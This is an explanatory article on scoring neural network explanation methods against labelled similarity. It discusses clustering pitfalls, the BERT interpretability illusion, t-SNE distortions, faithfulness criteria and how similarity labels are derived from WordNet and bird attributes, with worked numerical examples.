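# Ground-truth benchmarks for neural network explanation methods: scoring explanations against labelled similarity

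## Explanation methods and why judging clusters by eye is unreliable

An explanation method is a procedure for identifying what a trained neural network's output or internal state depended on. A network that labels photographs has millions of numerical weights, and a person who reads them will learn almost nothing about why the network labelled one photograph "horse". Explanation methods try to show why by picking out pixels or words, training examples, or features inside the network. Engineers use them to check whether a network gets its right answers for reasons that will hold outside the test set, and scientists use them to study how networks represent things.

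Explanations can be wrong, and people most often judge them by eye. They accept an explanation if the highlighted region of an image falls on the horse, or if the inputs in one group have something in common. This measures plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to a person) but not faithfulness (how well it reflects what the network computed). Ground-truth benchmarks replace this visual judgement with a score. In benchmarks built on labelled similarity, people decide in advance how alike certain classes or concepts are, for example that huskies are very similar to wolves but hardly similar to teapots, and the score measures how closely the explanations reproduce those labels.

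### Classifiers and four kinds of explanation

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph, computes a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Between the pixels and the scores are layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a non-linear function to the sum, usually one that turns negative sums into zero. With that function, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0 outputs 2 for the inputs 3 and 4, and 0 for the inputs 1 and 4. These outputs are called activations. The list of all activations in one layer is a vector, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

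A feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its contribution to an output. A heatmap shows these numbers as colours over an image. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) makes its heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the class score. Each neuron passes its share of the score down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a neuron holds a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its sum, they receive 4 and 2. The pixels' shares add up to the class score. An older technique, sensitivity analysis, measures how steeply the output would change if a pixel changed, and it can give different results. On a network that played the video game Breakout, relevance propagation highlighted the ball, while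 sensitivity analysis highlighted the area around it, where a ball would have altered the output most.

Other methods explain by example, returning either the training images that the network represents as most similar to the new image, usually found by comparing activations, or the training images that most influenced the output. A class representation is a single vector that stands for a whole class, such as the average activations across all horse photographs.

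The remaining kind of explanation concerns internal features and the concepts they may stand for, where a concept is a property that many inputs share. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, or sometimes a single neuron. It describes neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and another neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts, as this last one does, is called polysemantic. Researchers now often try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a few active features from a large set.

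### Comparing explanations and grouping them

Any of these explanations can be written as a list of numbers, called an explanation vector, which a computer can compare with another. The most common measure is cosine similarity, the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' overall size doesn't affect the result, so a faint heatmap and a strong one with the same pattern score 1.

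Suppose four heatmaps of horse photographs each have four entries, for the relevance on the horse's head, its legs, the background and the lower left corner:

| Heatmap | Head | Legs | Background | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each vector has length 5. The products for A and B add up to 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing by 5 × 5 = 25 gives a similarity of 0.96. The similarity is 0.80 for C and D, 0.48 for A and C, 0.36 for B and C, and 0 for D with either A or B.

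Clustering means sorting items into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. If every pair with a similarity above 0.7 belongs together, the four heatmaps fall into two clusters, A with B and C with D. At a threshold of 0.4, the similarity between A and C is enough to join all four into one cluster. The same heatmaps give different clusters depending on the threshold, and all real clustering algorithms have some such setting.

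In practice, a researcher computes explanations or activations for anywhere from a few hundred to many thousands of inputs, clusters them, and often plots them in two dimensions. The researcher then interprets the clusters by eye rather than with an algorithm, looking at the examples in each one, deciding what they have in common, and naming it.

### A case where it worked

Spectral Relevance Analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, applies this method to heatmaps. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks them all to the same small size (20 by 20 cells in their main runs), and links each one to its nearest neighbours. It then builds a matrix from these links and computes its eigenvalues, a set of characteristic numbers. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. In the example above, linking only A–B and C–D gives eigenvalues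 of 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Adding a link from A to C changes them to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. There is now strictly one group, but the low second eigenvalue shows that its two halves are only weakly connected. Real data look more like this second case, so the analyst looks for a sudden jump in the sequence of eigenvalues and then inspects the clusters it suggests.

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 images. One of the two models studied was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural design that summarises local image statistics. Its average precision on horses was 80.5%, close to the 81.6% of the other model, a neural network. Its horse heatmaps fell into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, and another on the hurdles of show-jumping courses. But in the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, the relevance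 lay on a source tag, a line of copyright text that appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output.

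People had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps before the clustering recovered it. With the neural network, the clustering revealed something they had missed. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing that, for some aeroplane pictures, the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders, where the software had padded the image into a square by repeating its edge pixels. The cluster analysis flagged the aeroplane class, and an experiment again followed. Padding with random noise instead of repeated pixels cut the aeroplane score more than any of the other fillings. In both cases, the clusters gave only grounds for suspicion, and the evidence came from testing edited images.

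### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show what can happen to a researcher who stops there. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 activations. They fed it 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For a given neuron, they took the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most.

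Neuron 221 of the last layer seemed to respond to different things in different datasets, although the model was the same. On the Quora questions, it looked like a detector of questions about what songs mean. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

To find out how common this was, the team annotated top-ten lists for 25 randomly chosen neurons. As controls, they also annotated top-ten lists for 33 random directions in activation space and 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators read each list. They knew which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were top activating or random.

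| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

The last row shows that the top sentences had more in common than would be expected by chance, so the annotators were not simply inventing patterns. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern was no sign that a neuron was special. Patterns also changed between collections, with each neuron yielding 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four.

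Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to geometry. The collections occupy different regions of the activation space, so the sentences farthest along any direction come from a different neighbourhood in each collection. BERT places similar sentences close together, so any neighbourhood has a theme. The annotators had mistaken the theme of a neighbourhood for the meaning of the direction. They also differed in how many patterns they reported, from an average of 0.56 per list to 1.6.

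Some directions did have a consistent meaning across all four datasets. The team sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs passed. Only 1.9% passed in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce, but the other pairs that passed in a single dataset would have misled anyone who tested only on that one.

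Using varied text reduces the risk of this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict one particular next word, using a large and varied text collection, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of the collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for a neuron that reaches its highest activation in only one kind of text.

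### A system with a known answer

Nobody knows the right answer for BERT, so one can show at most that several interpretations conflict. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a system that engineers understand completely. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the 3,510 transistors of a simulated MOS 6502 while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version.

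Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game, and some of the rest mattered to only one game. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and which game fails depends on which operations it uses. It would therefore be wrong to call the ones that only Donkey Kong needs "Donkey Kong transistors", although the logic of brain-lesion studies would suggest that name. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on screen, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct part in setting it. An earlier clustering by wiring pattern had sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one.

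Some of the paper's results were correct. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six components produced some that tracked the chip's clock and its signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information. Interpretability researchers cite the paper so often because lesions, tuning curves and compressed activity closely resemble methods used to study neural networks.

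Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect methods that fail on a simple, fully observed machine to succeed on a harder one, and they recommend testing analysis methods first on systems whose workings are known. They acknowledge that a brain is not a chip, that they applied the methods naively, and that they observed only a small part of the chip's behaviour. The first objection also applies to trained networks, which differ from chips too.

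### What a two-dimensional plot loses

Plots add their own distortion because they reduce a layer that may have hundreds of dimensions to two. The most popular tool for this reduction is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). It converts the distances from each point to the others into affinities, which work like probabilities of being a neighbour, then moves the dots on the page until their affinities match the originals as closely as possible. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count for each point.

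*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) tests t-SNE on synthetic data. Two clusters appeared about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out as the other. Three clusters appeared equally spaced at many settings, even though one pair was five times as far apart as another. When the perplexity was low, 500 points of random noise formed convincing clumps.

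*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that any cleanly clustered t-SNE plot could have come from data with almost no separation between clusters. The proof starts from the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE result unchanged. Each affinity is an exponential of the negative squared distance divided by the sum of all such exponentials for that point, so the constant cancels. For example, if two pairs of points have distance 1 within each pair and 3 across pairs, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 makes them 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. The gap between the distances shrinks from two thirds of the larger distance to less than 4% of it, yet both datasets have exactly the same possible plots.

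This trick preserves the order of neighbours, so such a plot can still show correctly which points are closest. But plots can also get this wrong. With 400 points in two clear clusters in 2,000 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues destroyed the clusters in the plot by adding one point at the centre. With a language model's vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 points could halve a standard measure of how well the plot separated the topics.

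A different tool would not remove the problem. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that in many situations no method can keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart in a fixed small number of dimensions. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a guide to good practice, advises authors to tell readers that the distances between clusters in plots of this kind may mean nothing, and to leave off tick marks, which encourage readers to measure those distances.

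Biologists, who use these plots to sort cells, disagree about how useful the plots are despite these warnings. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, judged the distortions bad enough to make the plots counter-productive for exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that this judgement relied on inadequate measures. They agree that the plots don't preserve distances, but when they measured how well the plots preserve neighbours and known classes, they found useful biological information. Their reply is persuasive, but it depends on having known classes to measure against. Where those are missing, it is sensible to check a plot against the full vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this when their plot showed four text collections as separate clusters, and confirmed the separation by training a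 simple classifier on all 768 activations.

### Whether a benchmark is the remedy

If judging clusters by eye is unreliable, an obvious alternative is to build a benchmark, as the rest of machine learning does. Olah and colleagues report that many researchers with a deep-learning background want benchmarks, while those from human–computer interaction would rather test explanations on users. Olah and colleagues themselves prefer to follow natural science, making claims about a particular network that an experiment could refute.

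Olah and colleagues give seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. For example, images optimised to excite these neurons contain curves, and when a picture is rotated, one neuron stops responding as the neuron for the next angle starts. The weights leading into the neurons can also be read as a procedure for finding curves. When Olah and colleagues set weights by hand to follow that procedure, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Anyone who understands a circuit, their word for a small group of connected features, should be able to predict what changes when its weights change. This is a far stricter test than naming a cluster. Its scope is narrow, as they acknowledge, because a claim about a dozen features is much more limited than a claim about what the whole network will do. It also gives people choosing between two explanation methods no easy way to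 compare them.

Zach Furman (2025) is more pessimistic about scores. He thinks most of machine learning can get by with loose statistics because public benchmarks such as ImageNet accuracy eventually expose bad ideas. Interpretability has no such benchmark, and he thinks researchers who bring the same habits to it will fool themselves. He argues that heatmaps, single neurons and sparse autoencoders each attracted great excitement and then stalled when stronger tests came along, though he allows that sparse autoencoders may still prove useful. He advises researchers to ask of every result where they might be fooling themselves and which concrete test would reveal it.

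Furman considers tests with a known answer valuable but doubts that they can play the role that ImageNet plays. Researchers cannot be sure that a network trained in the ordinary way learned the procedure they expected, and a network forced to learn a chosen procedure may no longer resemble the networks people care about. Labelled similarity has the same problem. A zoologist can confirm that two breeds of dog are alike, but a network trained on ordinary photographs may tell them apart by the lawns and sofas behind them, and a faithful explanation would then disagree with the label.

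## Deciding what the score should capture

Scoring an explanation requires comparing it with the world as people label it, the data that trained the network, or the network's own computation. These can differ, as when a network distinguishes similar dogs by the lawns and sofas behind them.

### True to the data or true to the model

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* how an explanation can fit the data but misdescribe the model. They study Shapley values, a feature attribution method from game theory. The method reveals an input's features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change it makes to the model's expected output. The observational version estimates the features still hidden from the revealed ones, using correlations in the data, while the interventional version ignores those correlations.

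Suppose a health model outputs a person's waist size and ignores body mass index. Both are on a standard scale (average 0, standard deviation 1), their correlation is 0.8, and the person has the value 1 on each. In the observational version, revealing body mass index first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and revealing the waist adds the other 0.2. In the reverse order, the waist adds 1 and body mass index adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.6 for the waist and 0.4 for body mass index, even though the model doesn't use body mass index. The interventional version gives 1 for the waist and 0 for body mass index. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a real model of five-year mortality, where body mass index received credit although they had left it out of the model.

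The interventional version is useful for explaining a model, and the observational version for learning about the data. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's model. In a simulation with real loan data, changing the features that ranked highest on the interventional version cut the predicted risk of default far more than changing those that ranked highest on the observational version. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to learn about the patients rather than the model. When Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct without first stating the assumptions behind them. The method in *ExplainerPFN* (2026) can only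 be true to the data, because it works from the data and the predictions without querying the model.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that it is dangerous to confuse an explanation's faithfulness to the model with its plausibility to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the plausible but unfaithful explanation that accompanies it.

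Good results with users don't show that an explanation is accurate about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model made its predictions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) likewise treats accuracy about the model and human understanding as separate steps, either of which can fail.

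Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They reject human gold labels as a test of faithfulness too, because these labels reflect what a model should do, and a faithful explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes. This is a serious objection to labelled similarity, which is a human gold label. A benchmark built on it measures plausibility unless separate evidence ties the labels to the model.

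Faithfulness also covers more than one quantity. For explanations that select a few words of a text, one common criterion is sufficiency, the drop in the model's score when only the selected words remain. A smaller drop is better. Another is comprehensiveness, the drop when those words are deleted, and a larger drop is better. Suppose a sentiment model gives the review "fine, not bad" a score of 0.9 for being positive. It gives 0.7 to "fine", 0.5 to "not", 0.8 to "not bad" and 0.4 to "fine, bad". Selecting "fine" is then better than selecting "not" on sufficiency (a drop of 0.2 against 0.4) but worse on comprehensiveness (0.1 against 0.5).

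| Selected word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| not | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |

The explanation "fine" is more faithful by sufficiency, but "not" is more faithful by comprehensiveness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that any two of three established criteria can rank explanations in opposite orders like this. In their view, the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle what an explanation claims about the model or which comparisons are relevant to that claim, so evaluators have to justify those choices by their intended use.

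### Two notions of ground truth

The term "ground truth" is similarly ambiguous. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes a data-based notion, the features responsible for the correct label, from a model-based one, the features that influence the model's prediction, even if they are spurious. The paper adopts the model-based notion.

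Their experiments use synthetic images of birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails, and the combination of parts determines the class. They remove one part at a time and record how far the class score drops. Suppose the score is 0.9 for the whole bird, 0.4 without the beak and 0.9 without the tail. The beak's importance is then 0.5 and the tail's is 0, even if the designer defined the class by its tail. The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. They could still measure what influenced the predictions of a classifier with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 0.63.

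A statement that huskies resemble wolves is at best data-based ground truth. An online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, classes comparison with human annotations as a test of plausibility. It reserves the term fidelity, or faithfulness, for tests on data constructed to allow only one rationale. DFKI notes that in both cases evaluators assume a model with accurate predictions makes them for the intended reason. This assumption is unsafe, because the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag was almost as precise as the neural network it was compared with.

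### From labels to explanations

The case for scoring explanations against labelled similarity rests on three premises:

1. The labels describe a real similarity. Huskies and wolves share a kind of muzzle, ears and coat that teapots lack.
2. The network uses what they share when it classifies them.
3. Faithful explanations of similar computations are similar, and faithful explanations of dissimilar computations are dissimilar.

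If all three premises hold, faithful explanations for huskies and wolves should be more alike than those for huskies and teapots. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on a version of the third premise, though they think it is more useful for exposing unfaithful methods than for certifying faithful ones.

If the network relies on a shortcut, the second premise fails but the others still hold. Suppose a network separates wolves from huskies mainly by the snow behind the wolves and the lawns behind the huskies, and each heatmap has four entries, for ears, muzzle, snow and lawn. A faithful method might give (0, 3, 4, 0) for a wolf and (0, 3, 0, 4) for a husky, with a cosine similarity of 9/25 = 0.36. A method that ignores the network and outlines whatever animal is in the picture might give (3, 4, 0, 0) and (4, 3, 0, 0), with a similarity of 0.96. The animals still look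 alike, and the faithful explanations correctly reflect two different computations, but the unfaithful method scores higher against the label "very similar".

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues faced this problem in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), which tests explanations that return the most similar training example. In their subclass test, they randomly merge a dataset's classes into two, train a model on those, and check whether the returned example comes from the same original class as the input. They concede that every explanation would fail if the model ignored the original classes. To check that it didn't, they plotted its activations in two dimensions and found fairly clear clusters for handwritten digits and questions, but only vague ones for photographs and news articles. Such plots can mislead, so they are weak support for a premise on which the whole test depends.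 Experiments on the inputs or the training data give stronger evidence. For example, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds that carry no information about the class.

Even when all three premises hold, a high score is weaker evidence for an explanation method than a low score is against it. Faithful explanations should reproduce the labels, but unfaithful ones can too, as those from the animal-outlining method do.

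### Requirements for a score

To make such undeserved success difficult, a score should first depend on the model, so that it falls when the trained network is replaced with one whose weights are random. The subclass test alone doesn't ensure this. Hanawa and colleagues included a baseline that compares raw inputs and so returns the same examples whatever the network. It succeeded 64.4% of the time on average, while comparing activations in the last hidden layer succeeded 63.1% of the time, though the second average leaves out models without hidden layers. They treat their label tests as measuring only plausibility, and use a separate test with a randomised model as a minimum requirement for faithfulness.

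The score should also reward methods for separating near pairs from far ones. An average over only the pairs labelled similar doesn't do this. Under that average, a method whose explanations have a similarity of 0.9 for husky and wolf, and also 0.9 for husky and teapot, would beat one with 0.7 and 0.1. Subtracting the far pair's similarity from the near pair's gives the first method 0 and the second 0.6, which reverses the order.

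Similarity comes in degrees, which a score built on yes-or-no labels can't capture. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies an image classifier that represents each class by at most five internal features. Many of these are polysemantic, and the researchers split them into separate concepts by clustering the network's activation patterns. One of their scores averages the labelled similarity of all pairs of classes that share a concept. On a mixture of 200 bird classes and 196 car classes, a pair counts as 1 if both are birds or both are cars, and as 0 otherwise. Splitting the features raised this score from 0.62 to 1.00, but a concept shared by gulls and hummingbirds would not have lowered it. On the birds alone, with graded labels based on 312 annotated attributes, the score rose only from 0.64 to 0.70.

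To interpret a score, readers need to know its chance level, which is the result for explanations that carry no information. One of the measures in Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' study scales two heatmaps to sum to 1, takes the smaller value in each cell and adds these up. This measure has no fixed chance level, because a uniform heatmap over four cells scores 0.5 if the true importance is split equally between two cells and 0.25 if it all lies in one. On silhouettes of the birds, sensitivity analysis scored 0.378 on this measure, almost level with the best method's 0.380. On a measure of how well a heatmap ranks relevant regions above random ones, where chance is 0.5, sensitivity analysis scored 0.500.

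A method shouldn't score highly just for finding inputs that look alike. In another of Hanawa and colleagues' tests, the example a method returns only has to belong to the class that the model predicted. Comparing pixels passed this test 93% of the time on handwritten digits, because two sevens cover much the same part of the image, but 26% of the time on colour photographs in ten classes. A method could therefore do very well on the digits without revealing anything about the network.

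Making every explanation alike shouldn't improve a method's score either. Suppose three pairs of closely related birds have labelled similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the score is the average error. An explanation method that gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 gets the order and spacing right but has an error of 0.3. One that returns the same explanation for every bird gives 1, 1 and 1, and has an error of 0.2. The same-class test avoids this fault when classes are balanced. Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions, which estimate how much leaving out a training example would hurt a prediction, kept returning the same few images because those images had unusually long vectors. With a small network on the ten photograph classes, influence functions passed the test 10% of the time, the same as guessing.

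Finally, making every group tiny shouldn't improve a score for clusters or concepts. Suppose two gulls have a labelled similarity of 0.9 and each has 0.3 with a hummingbird. A group of all three averages 0.5, but moving the hummingbird into a group of its own, where it has no pairs to count, raises the average to 0.9. Norrenbrock and colleagues' results for a simple splitting baseline on the bird images show the same danger:

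| Groups per feature | Labelled similarity within groups | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Some splitting was justified, since the paper's own method also reached 0.70 and left the loss at 0.69. But choosing by the label score alone would lead to further splitting, even as the classifier's predictions get worse.

### Concepts without names

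A score could meet all of these requirements and still be based on the wrong concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that networks have concepts for which people have no words, and that even the familiar-looking ones probably differ from ours. It cites the 37th move of AlphaGo, a Go program, in its second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised experts and which nobody has fully explained. Researchers have also extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias. A researcher who finds a neuron that tracks positive and negative reviews will call it a "sentiment neuron" and stop looking for ways it differs from human sentiment.

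On this view, scoring against human labels could penalise an explanation for correctly describing the network. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to both black and brown. A language-based score would count this as one coherent concept, "dark", even if the network treats the two colours as unrelated.

Hewitt and colleagues prefer to invent new words and judge them by whether they help people communicate with the model. They trained one to capture which responses the language model Gemma rates highly. When they asked for extremely good responses in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The difference is modest, but the test needs no human label for the concept.

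The objection defeats any claim that a set of labels covers everything a network represents, but labels can still test whether an explanation method recovers known structure. Chess engines contain correlates of both familiar concepts, such as king safety, and unfamiliar ones. If a method misses the familiar ones, there is little reason to trust it when it reports a new one. The test doesn't have to name concepts. For their mixture of birds and cars, Norrenbrock and colleagues assume only that the two share no concept except colour, and that colour varies too much within each car class to matter. Any feature that the classifier assigns to both birds and cars then almost certainly covers at least two concepts. A perfect score shows that a method has separated the bird concepts from the car concepts, but it could still have missed many distinctions among the birds. When nobody knows whether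 two classes or concepts are alike, the score should leave out the pair rather than count it as dissimilar.

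## Obtaining labels of similarity

A benchmark with 200 classes has 19,900 pairs of classes, and ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, has 499,500. That is too many to rate carefully by hand, so benchmark builders derive similarity scores from existing sources, such as class labels, a dictionary or lists of attributes, or they combine many small human judgements. These approaches measure different kinds of similarity and can rank the same pairs in opposite orders.

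### Shared class membership

The simplest rule labels a pair 1 if both members belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. It applies to single images, as when Hanawa and colleagues checked whether two images shared a hidden subclass, and to whole classes, as in the mixture of birds and cars. The labels take no extra work to obtain, and few people will dispute a label such as "bird" for a gull.

Such yes-or-no labels treat a gull as no more similar to a tern than to a lorry, but using several levels of membership captures some degrees of similarity. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (CUB-2011), by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes bird photographs that come with each species' order, family and genus. Counting shared levels gives 3 for two cowbirds of the same genus, 1 for a cowbird and a sparrow, which share only their order, and 0 for a cowbird and a gull. For everyday objects,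 *THINGSplus* provides 53 broad categories with ratings of how typical each member is, so a benchmark could give less typical members less weight.

Even class labels contain mistakes. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of classifiers for closely related classes, reports that about 4% of CUB-2011's species labels are wrong. If the errors are independent, both labels are right for about 0.96 × 0.96 = 92% of image pairs. The study's corrected version of the dataset drops 252 of the 11,788 images because the birds in them belong to none of the 200 species.

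### Distance in a taxonomy

WordNet is a database of English words that links each noun to more general ones. A retriever, for example, is a sporting dog, which is a hunting dog, and so on up to "entity". ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so every ImageNet class has a position in this hierarchy. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) lists the full chains for three classes. Counting "entity" as depth 1, "golden retriever" is at depth 18, "garbage truck" at depth 12 and "coral reef" at depth 8.

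Two common measures turn these positions into similarities. Path similarity is 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of steps from one class up to the nearest shared ancestor and down to the other class. Wu–Palmer similarity is twice the depth of that ancestor divided by the sum of the two classes' depths. The nearest shared ancestor of the golden retriever and the garbage truck is "whole", at depth 4. Getting from the retriever to the truck takes 14 steps up and 8 down, so path similarity is 1/23 = 0.043, and Wu–Palmer similarity is 8/30 = 0.27. The table adds the other pairs and the Labrador retriever, which is also directly below "retriever".

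| Pair | Shared ancestor (depth) | Steps | Path | Wu–Palmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever, Labrador retriever | retriever (17) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Golden retriever, garbage truck | whole (4) | 22 | 0.043 | 0.27 |
| Golden retriever, coral reef | object (3) | 20 | 0.048 | 0.23 |
| Garbage truck, coral reef | object (3) | 14 | 0.067 | 0.30 |

Both measures score the two retrievers as by far the most similar pair, but their ranking of the other rows makes little sense. They give opposite answers on whether a retriever is closer to a truck or to a reef. Both also score the truck and the reef as the most similar of the three unrelated pairs, only because WordNet has fewer levels for trucks and reefs than for dogs. Filus and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the depth of the shared ancestor does not indicate similarity when it is below 5. A benchmark should therefore treat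 such pairs as equally dissimilar and not reward an explanation method for reproducing their order.

The details of the calculation affect the scores too. WordNet also lists "dog" under "domestic animal", and that shortcut makes the path between retriever and truck five steps shorter, which raises their path similarity from 0.043 to 0.056. Words with several meanings cause worse errors. When Filus and colleagues matched another dataset's classes to WordNet, the default entry for "plate" was home plate in baseball, and they had to correct it to the dish.

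Apart from such slips, taxonomic labels are easy to obtain, reproducible and independent of any network. They also depend little on the formula used to calculate similarity. In *Not just a matter of semantics*, Brust and Denzler (2018) compared five WordNet measures on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put all pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation between measures was 0.89. However, all five measures use the same hierarchy, so their agreement is not evidence that the hierarchy matches how a network represents similarity.

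### Attribute annotations

Attributes describe visible features. The CUB-2011 vocabulary, which Wah and colleagues took from an online tool for identifying birds, has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. For example, the group for belly colour has 15 options. For each photograph, crowdworkers recorded which attributes they saw and how certain they were.

*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an earlier classifier that represents each class by a few features, turns these answers into similarities in two steps. It first computes, for each species and attribute, the fraction of the species' images in which a person saw the attribute. Most species have about 60 images, so an attribute marked in 54 of them gets 0.9. This gives each species a vector of 312 frequencies. The paper then computes the cosine similarity between the vectors of every pair of species, which produces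 a 200 by 200 matrix. The Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird, which people tell apart by the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye, score 0.97. The paper's Structural Grounding score compares a classifier's class similarities with the highest values in this matrix.

The labels are graded, a reader can trace every number back to named attributes, and no neural network takes part. But a plain cosine has a weakness that three attributes are enough to show. Suppose the first is something all the birds share, and three species have these frequencies:

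- a = (1, 0.9, 0.1)
- b = (1, 0.8, 0.2)
- c = (1, 0.1, 0.9)

For a and b, the products add up to 1 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 1.74, and the vectors' lengths are 1.349 and 1.296, so the cosine is 0.995. For a and c, the cosine is 1.18/1.82 = 0.65, which is fairly high for two species that differ sharply in every attribute that varies. Without the first attribute, which all three species share, the cosines are 0.99 and 0.22, so including it hardly changes the similarity of a and b but roughly triples that of a and c.

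Shared attributes therefore raise similarities across the whole matrix and narrow the differences between them. They can also change how pairs of species rank. Two species with frequencies (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.1) share only the attribute that every bird has, yet their cosine is 0.99, above the 0.65 for a and c. Without that attribute, their cosine is 0, below the 0.22 for a and c.

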